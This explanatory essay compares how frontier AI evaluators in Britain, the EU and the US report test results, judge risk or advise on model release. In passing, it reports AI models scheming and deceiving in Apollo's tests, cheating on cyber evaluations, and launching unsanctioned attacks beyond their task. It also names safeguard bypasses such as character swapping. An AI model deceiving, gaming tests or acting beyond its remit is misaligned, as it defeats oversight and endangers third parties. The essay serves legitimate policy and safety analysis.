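# Should frontier AI evaluators recommend whether to release a model, or only report findings?

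## What can an evaluator's report say?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies train these models, and each developer decides whether and when to release its own. A frontier model evaluation tests what one of these models can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Evaluators are public or private bodies outside the developer that run their own tests or check the developer's.

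People who design testing regimes disagree about what an evaluator's report should include. The evaluator can report only the test results, or can also judge how dangerous the model is, what the developer should fix, and whether the model should be released.

### How evaluators test a model

Automated tests are the easiest to run at scale. Software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a second program, often another language model, grades the answers. Some tests are multiple choice, and others have open-ended answers graded against a written rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation encourages testers to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they meant to measure. It advises evaluators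 to check a sample of the machine's grades against human judgment.

Other tests need more than a list of questions. Agentic tests give the model tools and a long task to finish alone, such as breaking into a computer. Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than whether it can. In red-teaming, experts attack the model's safeguards as a criminal might, by rewording a forbidden request or pressing the request over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among that industry body's member developers, reports that training a model to refuse often changes it only shallowly and leaves the harmful ability within reach. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do a task, by comparing a group given the model with a group given only ordinary means, such as internet search.

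An evaluation score partly measures the tester's effort at elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. A poor prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability that a determined user would find. The Network also warns of the opposite error, in which testers tune their method too closely to the test.

The best-known public evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among private evaluators, METR specialises in measuring how much a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research in testing whether models scheme against the people who run them. Private evaluators mostly work by invitation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in, or commissions and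 pays for them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with access like an employee's.

Testing can start on an unfinished version of a model and continue long after release. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish checks on the model before release, on a product that someone builds with it, on its deployment in a particular setting, and on the system once people use it. Results go out of date quickly at every stage because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

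### Six versions of one report

Take an invented case. An evaluator gives a model 30 computer-intrusion tasks, each on a practice network with a hidden file to steal, and the model completes 18. The most modest thing the evaluator can write is a finding, a statement of what it tested, how, and with what result, including the uncertainty:

> The model completed 18 of 30 tasks. It worked alone, with standard hacking tools, one attempt per task and an eight-hour limit. We tested a version without refusal training. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, the true success rate probably lies between 42 and 75 per cent. We did not test the model against networks with active defenders.

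OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an evaluator's report needs to disclose the system tested, its tools and test set-up, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on validity. Kalkar and colleagues add that "insufficient evidence" must count as a finding, because otherwise a developer could pass by withholding information.

The evaluator can next compare the finding with a preset threshold:

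> The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes half of these tasks. This model completed 60 per cent, so it has crossed that threshold.

Someone, usually the developer, must set that line beforehand, and the evaluator may disagree with it. The evaluator also needs a rule for handling uncertain results. A model with a true success rate of exactly one half would complete 18 or more of 30 such tasks about 18 per cent of the time by chance. Given a score of 18 out of 30, an evaluator who goes by the observed score would report that the model had crossed the line, while one who requires the whole range of plausible values to be above the line would call the result inconclusive.

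A risk judgment states how likely and how severe harm from the model is, given its safeguards:

> With the current safeguards, we think it likely that criminals of modest skill could use the model to break into small, poorly defended firms, but unlikely that they could disrupt a power grid.

The 30 tasks alone do not establish this. The evaluator has had to bring in facts from elsewhere about who the attackers are, what they could already do without the model, how often the safeguards fail, and how well real firms defend themselves. Attendees at a discussion that UK AISI wrote up similarly noted that evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, do not always measure risk. Developers also assess risk in a separate stage. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which internal teams first ask whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and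 ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Mitigation advice names the safeguards that the developer should add or repair:

> The developer should block mass scanning of outside networks and should verify the identity of customers who ask for intrusion work.

Here the evaluator makes a causal claim, that these repairs would lower the risk. This puts it in an awkward position, because it may later have to grade a repair it designed. To avoid this, Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to describe the problem and the evidence that would show the developer has dealt with it. They would also forbid evaluators to sell repair or advisory services to the companies they assess, a rule modelled on the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the firms they audit.

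A release recommendation is non-binding advice to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model:

> We advise the developer to delay general release until it has made these changes, and meanwhile to give access only to vetted security firms.

To recommend for or against release, an evaluator has to weigh the danger against what people lose by waiting. A model's hacking skill, for example, could also help defenders find holes in their own networks. A rival's model with equal ability may already be on sale, in which case delay would do little to reduce the danger. The evaluator also needs a view on how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values as well as fact.

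Apollo Research made such a recommendation in 2025, after Anthropic contracted with it to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Although Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed, it found such high rates of deception that it advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally". The advice applied only to that snapshot. Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to a flaw it had not yet fixed in that version, and it had no results from the same tests for the final model.

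Last comes the binding decision:

> The developer may not release this model until it has passed a second test.

A binding decision on whether to release a model requires no more knowledge than a recommendation does. It does need the backing of a law or a contract, and an evaluator with the power to make it has become a regulator.

### Four choices inside one question

An evaluator can include or omit each of four kinds of statement that lie between a bare finding and a binding decision. It can compare results with a threshold without judging the risk, judge the risk but leave repairs to the developer's engineers, or advise on repairs in detail without saying whether to release the model.

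Existing proposals mix these kinds of statement. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators verify whether a system meets specified requirements, which is already a comparison with a preset threshold, although their phrase "evidence, not verdicts" sounds like a findings-only mandate, a rule that evaluators report findings and leave conclusions about release to others. Brundage and colleagues would have the report contain an overall conclusion, which may be about the level of risk, and recommendations for remedying any problems, but they do not list advice on release. The Frontier Model Forum asks outside assessors for "actionable recommendations" that can inform developers' decisions, and the recommendations it describes in most detail are about improving the tests. Saying that all three favour "recommendations", or that all three favour "findings", therefore tells a reader very little about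 what they propose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) records little consensus on how developers and others should disclose outside results or act on them.

### Independence, capture and accountability

Independence is an evaluator's freedom to choose its tests, reach its conclusions and publish them without pressure from those affected. Developers currently decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and researchers who test a model uninvited risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Invited evaluators face a similar problem. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, caution that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. An evaluator that regularly makes release recommendations could therefore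 lose its independence, because advice to delay a launch hurts a developer more than a score does, and the developer can invite someone else next time. But limiting evaluators to findings also restricts their freedom to reach conclusions, and it leaves the developer to explain publicly what a score such as 18 out of 30 means.

Capture means that an evaluator's work comes to favour the interests of those it assesses or those who control it. A developer can show "we advise release" to customers and investors who would never read a table of results, so it has more reason to seek a favourable recommendation than a favourable score. A public evaluator may face similar pressure from a minister who wants the launch to go ahead. An evaluator that reports only findings can also be captured, because it can test less thoroughly. With poorer tools and a shorter time limit, the model in the example might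 complete 9 tasks instead of 18, and the reported finding would still be true. An open recommendation at least gives outsiders a position to check against later events.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a release decision and bear its consequences. When evaluators only report findings, the developer is clearly accountable for the decision. If an evaluator recommends release and something goes wrong, the developer can blame the evaluator, and the evaluator can reply that the developer released the model. A recommendation against release makes the developer more accountable, because a developer who goes ahead has a specific objection to answer. How much more depends on whether there is a duty to respond, a rule that whoever receives a recommendation must accept it or publish reasons for refusing. A binding decision moves the duty of accountability to the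 body that issues it, which is an improvement only if someone can enforce that duty.

### The case for stopping, and the case for going on

The argument for having evaluators report only findings starts with the limits of their expertise. Knowing how to test whether a model can break into a network gives them no special insight into what the model is worth to a hospital, or how much danger the public should accept. Kalkar and colleagues leave those questions to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, who hold different powers and may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They point out that one office may use a model to screen job applicants while another uses it to draft emails, and that only the first use may warrant an independent evaluation. A single verdict on the model would suit neither office well. Evaluation methods are also new, and some questions have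 no validated test, so a firm recommendation could make weak evidence seem stronger than it is. Finally, an evaluator with no say over the launch has less to fear from reporting bad news and can expect to be given access to the next model.

Supporters of recommendations can answer that a finding is only useful to someone able to interpret it. A minister or board member who reads "18 of 30" does not know whether the tasks were hard, or whether a better prompt would have raised the score to 25. The people who watched the model work have a much better idea. Outsiders cannot always redo the reasoning from the published results because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take expert judgment to interpret. If the evaluator makes no recommendation, the decision is left to the developer. Brundage and colleagues write that the developer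 has a conflict of interest, because it must decide whether its system is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position, and its safety staff can face pressure to sign off early. A non-binding recommendation leaves the developer free to release the model against advice, but the developer would then know what the testers concluded, and so would the public if the advice were published.

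## What may the British and European testing bodies say?

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power over any model and has largely set its own rules for what its reports include. In the European Union, a law sets out who may issue a warning about a model, who may test it and who may force it off the market.

### A testing body without a statute

The British government founded UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 as a research organisation within government. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Because it is publicly funded, it does not rely on fees from developers, but it still needs them to provide the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

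The AI Security Institute therefore works by voluntary agreement. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026, and voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government intended to give the institute a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. Parliament had still passed no such law by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee's list of ten gaps included the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

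The government has not ruled out a law. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October 2026, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the legal changes in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, concerned protecting hospitals and utilities and reporting serious incidents and near misses, not UK AISI's access to models.

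The weakness of voluntary access had become obvious a few weeks earlier. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The US government dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access resumed.

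UK AISI had not been publicly advising developers to delay their models, but it still lost access because a foreign government intervened. This bears on the argument that an evaluator with no say over launches can expect developers to keep inviting it back. Restraint in its reports may keep developers friendly, but it could not prevent the intervention. A British statute might not have prevented it either because, as the MPs note, most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

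### Why UK AISI will not certify a model

Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. They also said the companies are ultimately responsible for their models' safety.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published a few weeks earlier, gives the scientific reasons. It describes the science as too young for an outside evaluator to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute could not claim that its elicitation drew out nearly as much from a model as a determined attacker would, and its experts usually ran each red-teaming scenario only once. Time was also short. A light round of automated tests took one to two weeks including the write-up, while the deepest assessments, with full red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies,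 could take several weeks.

Some of these problems have persisted. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes the capability a test measures. A certificate based on a test with a low cap could therefore be wrong as soon as a customer paid for more computing power.

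UK AISI can refuse to certify models as safe and still warn about dangerous ones, and the two judgments need different evidence. One successful break-in is good evidence that a model can break into a system of that kind, while a hundred failed attempts are weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. The immaturity of the science is therefore a better reason to withhold approval than to withhold a warning.

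UK AISI does not object to thresholds either. *Early lessons* set a long-term goal of defining in advance which test results would count as crossing each capability threshold. It also described a full set of thresholds as part of a gold standard for release decisions.

### What it publishes and what it keeps back

UK AISI has become more open. The trade association techUK (2024) reported in February that the institute would not disclose detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. A second reason, according to Ilott and Leung, was that the results often contain sensitive material. By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models, but it acknowledged in its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies.

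In 2026 it published a series of reports on named models. It also published an account of its own failure in one of its cyber tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

UK AISI still gives much of its advice to developers in private. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister described part of its job as working with developers to strengthen security and alignment before release (Narayan, 2026). *Early lessons* gives the example of a developer improving its safeguards after hearing which attacks had got through. This work is useful, but it is hard to hold anyone to account for it, because the public will probably never know if UK AISI privately urges a fix and the developer releases the model without it.

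### Which statements the 2026 reports contain

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model, which Anthropic developed and which has strong hacking skills, completed 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. These are the same kind of hidden-file exercise as in the invented example. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

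The testers also gave Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a human 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment. The institute cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way.

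The report then goes beyond findings to conclude that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given access to the network. It leaves open whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the practice networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This conclusion is only part of a risk judgment, since it leaves out the likelihood and scale of harm and the effect of Anthropic's safeguards.

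In the report, the institute also advises organisations that could be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep logs. It makes no public request of Anthropic, does not compare the results with a preset threshold, and makes no recommendation about release.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers the model's propensity, or what it tends to do, instead of what it is capable of. Before OpenAI released the model publicly, the institute tested whether it would attack targets outside the exercise when told only to complete a cyber evaluation. The testers looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. Another AI model simulated the surroundings, so nothing real was at risk. The testers switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block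 this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. They found that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved a harder practice network, again with their safeguards switched off. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are on. Because of this caveat, readers should not treat the result as a risk judgment.

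A harder case arose in July 2026, when UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had already put the model on sale and planned to let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out before the planned release of the weights. Advice to wait would have had a clear purpose then, because nobody can take back weights once other people have copied them.

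The evaluators mainly concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. On one set of 41 tasks, it achieved no full exploits, while the leading American models achieved 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evaluators also judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems, in almost the same words as the Mythos Preview report. Readers could find the ranking reassuring and the capability judgment alarming, and had to work out for themselves what the two together implied for releasing the weights.

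UK AISI is much bolder when it discusses AI in general. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the AI Security Institute's letter (2026) the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as being "highly uncertain" but believing that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. These are risk judgments about the whole field. In October it had also given the industry mitigation advice, setting out the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed.

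The closest thing to a release recommendation came from a politician, Narayan, who said in the October announcement that developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. He did not name a model or say what adequate control would be.

### The charge that testing is not enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argues that testing without the power to act on the results gives inadequate assurance. The 2026 reports illustrate this concern. UK AISI can find that a model attacks outside targets more often than its predecessors, and the developer can still release it the next day without explaining why. The MPs' committee similarly wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.

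UK AISI replies that the science cannot yet support certification. That is a good answer to anyone who wants the state to declare models safe, and a wrong certificate could do harm by encouraging hospitals or banks to be less careful. But it does not answer the whole complaint. A legal right to test a model before release would not depend on mature science, because its purpose would be to collect better evidence. A rule that developers must reply in public when UK AISI reports a serious problem would not depend on it either.

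It is harder to judge whether testing bodies should have the power to delay a release. The tests are immature, and a misleading result could keep a useful model from the public for months. But whoever decides on a release has to rely on the same immature evidence, and in Britain the developer decides.

The MPs would give the decision to ministers, because they wrote that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the choice. This would meet the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection without making UK AISI a regulator, and UK AISI could keep reporting only findings. But ministers would need help interpreting them, most likely from UK AISI's own staff.

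### From alert to recall in the European Union

The EU backs testing with legal powers. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on the developers of those that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, but does not need a licence and decides for itself when to launch.

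The European Commission, the EU's executive, is responsible for enforcement through its AI Office. Suppose the invented model from the opening example went on sale in Europe.

The first warning might come from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects and who must have no ties to AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give facts and reasons, so a score of 18 out of 30 would not be enough on its own. The panel would also have to explain why it suspected a danger to Europe. An alert is therefore a kind of risk judgment, though it requires only suspicion. The panel does not have to recommend a remedy, but it may add any information it considers relevant, which could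 include an opinion.

Article 90 does not require the Commission to act on an alert or respond to it, and the Commission need not publish reasons for doing nothing. It may use its powers to investigate after informing a board of representatives from the member states. Drug regulators' advisory committees work similarly, with outside experts giving advice and officials making the decision.

If the Commission pursues the case, it can demand documents from the developer under Article 91. If the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The AI Office may also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to run the tests. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other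 technical means, including the source code. Before requiring access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.

UK AISI has no such right. A developer that withholds access from the Commission, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

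Under Article 93, the Commission may then require the developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to mitigate a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of one, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Recall would achieve little if people had already downloaded the model's weights. The Act calls all three measures requests, but a developer that refuses faces the same fines, so they are in effect binding. The developer can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

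Under these articles, someone in Brussels has to interpret the test results, because the Commission cannot require mitigation on the ground of a serious and substantiated concern until a person has judged that the results amount to one. The outside experts who run the tests could still report only results and leave the interpretation to the AI Office. Accountability is clearer than in Britain, because one institution must justify its order and a developer can challenge it in court. But this arrangement also places testing and decision-making in the same institution. An AI Office evaluator works for the body that will have to defend a recall to an angry company and its government, and may feel pressure to write a report that makes the decision easier.

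The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal did not change Articles 90 to 93. At the start of December 2026 the enforcement powers were four months old, and the Act does not oblige the Commission to announce early steps such as a request for documents or a structured dialogue, so outsiders have little evidence of how the system works in practice.

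### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

Most of the outside testing that the European system relies on happens earlier, under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance another way.

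Signatories with systemic-risk models must write a safety framework that states in advance which levels of risk they will accept. Many developers already had something similar. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The Code also expects signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. A signatory can skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when assessing risk.

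Before launch, the developer sends the AI Office a model report, in which it must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders' input informed the decision. The report must include or link to any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify not using one.

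Under the Code, therefore, the developer judges the risk and decides whether to release the model. The evaluator mainly provides evidence but may say more. If Apollo Research advised against releasing a model under these rules, as it did with the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, its advice could reach the AI Office along with the test results. The developer would then have to give the regulator its reasons for going ahead. This is close to a duty to respond, except that the public may see only a summary.

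| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Developers; UK AISI, if they agree | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office or its appointed experts can also test |
| **Who advises** | UK AISI advises ministers and developers, with no public recommendations on release | The scientific panel can alert the AI Office; outside evaluators report to developers |
| **Who decides** | The developer | The developer decides on launch; the Commission can require repairs, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
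| **What is public** | Selected results and general warnings, but little of the advice to developers | Summaries of developers' model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk, and whatever evaluators choose and are free to publish |

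## How has the United States divided testing from release decisions?

At the start of 2026, the American system was much like the British one. A small government unit tested models by agreement with the developers, and the developers decided what to release. By the end of June, federal officials had made Anthropic withdraw two models and had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. The testing unit was by then under orders to stop publishing its results.

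### Testing by agreement

The unit, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), he presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, such as hacking, but gave it no say over which models developers could release.

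By May 2026 five developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated earlier agreements, and on 5 May CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could look for dangerous abilities. In earlier work with Anthropic, testers had found that an attacker could get past a model's safeguards by swapping characters or by claiming that a human had already done a review, and Anthropic fixed the flaws.

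In that case, CAISI helped measure the problem, and Anthropic judged how serious it was and decided what to do. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what developers release, not on how many models it tests. CAISI's work with Anthropic meets that standard because it led to repairs.

CAISI also published reports on Chinese models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter crediting CAISI with exposing significant security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open models, so that American businesses could avoid them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Buyers could use these reports, but advice on release would have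 had little point because DeepSeek's models were already available and the company was beyond American control.

CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and its leadership was insecure. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the directorship after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Burns had already given up his Anthropic shares, and the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. Although a ban on hiring directors from the companies CAISI tests would be a reasonable guard against capture, any successor could see that the job depended on the White House's goodwill.

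### What the June order set up

Also in April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking skills, and the White House began to draft a response. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting White House and other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

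The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. Release to the general public may come later.

A draft from May allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The signed order includes the secretary, acting through NIST's director, but does not name CAISI, the unit that had already assessed more than 40 models.

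If the developer of the invented model in the opening example took it to the NSA, the agency would compare its own results with a secret threshold and tell the developer whether the model was covered. The developer might not learn how close the model had come, because the order has agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". The order also does not direct anyone to judge whether the safeguards reduce the danger, advise on repairs, or recommend for or against release. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to design a pathogen would not be covered.

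On paper, the government measures and classifies models, and the developer decides whether to release them. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

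The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider has the access needed to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, do the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. This would separate measurement from judgment without making the test questions public.

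### The halt on publication

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

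This concern has some merit, because a report on which attacks a model can complete may also interest attackers. But UK AISI had published Mythos Preview's success rates in April. If those rates were safe to publish, this concern alone does not justify a complete halt in the United States.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June. He accepted that the NSA should have a leading role in protecting critical systems, but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". His main argument was that publishing helps research, because outside evaluators and developers build better tests when they can read CAISI's.

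Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to complain that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, contrary to the administration's own plan (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as CAISI's director, had resigned in July after three months, although Khanna cites press reports that the White House had forced him out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

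Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, including the finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A testing body that publishes its results on foreign models but withholds those on domestic ones can mislead readers without making a false statement, because readers cannot see whether the domestic models fail in the same way.

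Neither Budd nor Khanna asked CAISI to recommend for or against releases. They wanted to read its findings.

### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, that same week. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

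This decision was binding, and its legal basis was export control, which lies outside the order's voluntary framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the episode at length but names no test result behind the decision. Officials may well have had one, since CAISI was still testing models inside the government and belongs to the department that imposed the controls. But the classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, so there may have been no official threshold to apply on 12 June.

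Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It had already shown the government its launch plans and the model's capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

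In this case the government had at least seen some evidence about the model. But the Center for American Progress cites no test result for the restriction either, and doesn't identify what changed in the twelve days before the approval. OpenAI might have improved its safeguards, the partners might have used the time to repair their own systems, or officials might have decided they had been too cautious. The next developer would draw a different lesson from each explanation.

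A named department formally imposed the export controls. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI agreed to a government request, so each could say the other was responsible for the delay. An outsider who thought the delay was too long or too short would have had trouble finding out who was responsible.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS also carried, that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan is not a neutral source, since he worked for the previous administration and thought the government had overreacted. His diagnosis is still awkward for the White House, because CAISI did employ experts in testing models and officials had just told it to stop publishing.

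### The framework nobody outside may read

The voluntary framework was ready in time for the order's deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the administration did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would begin using them.

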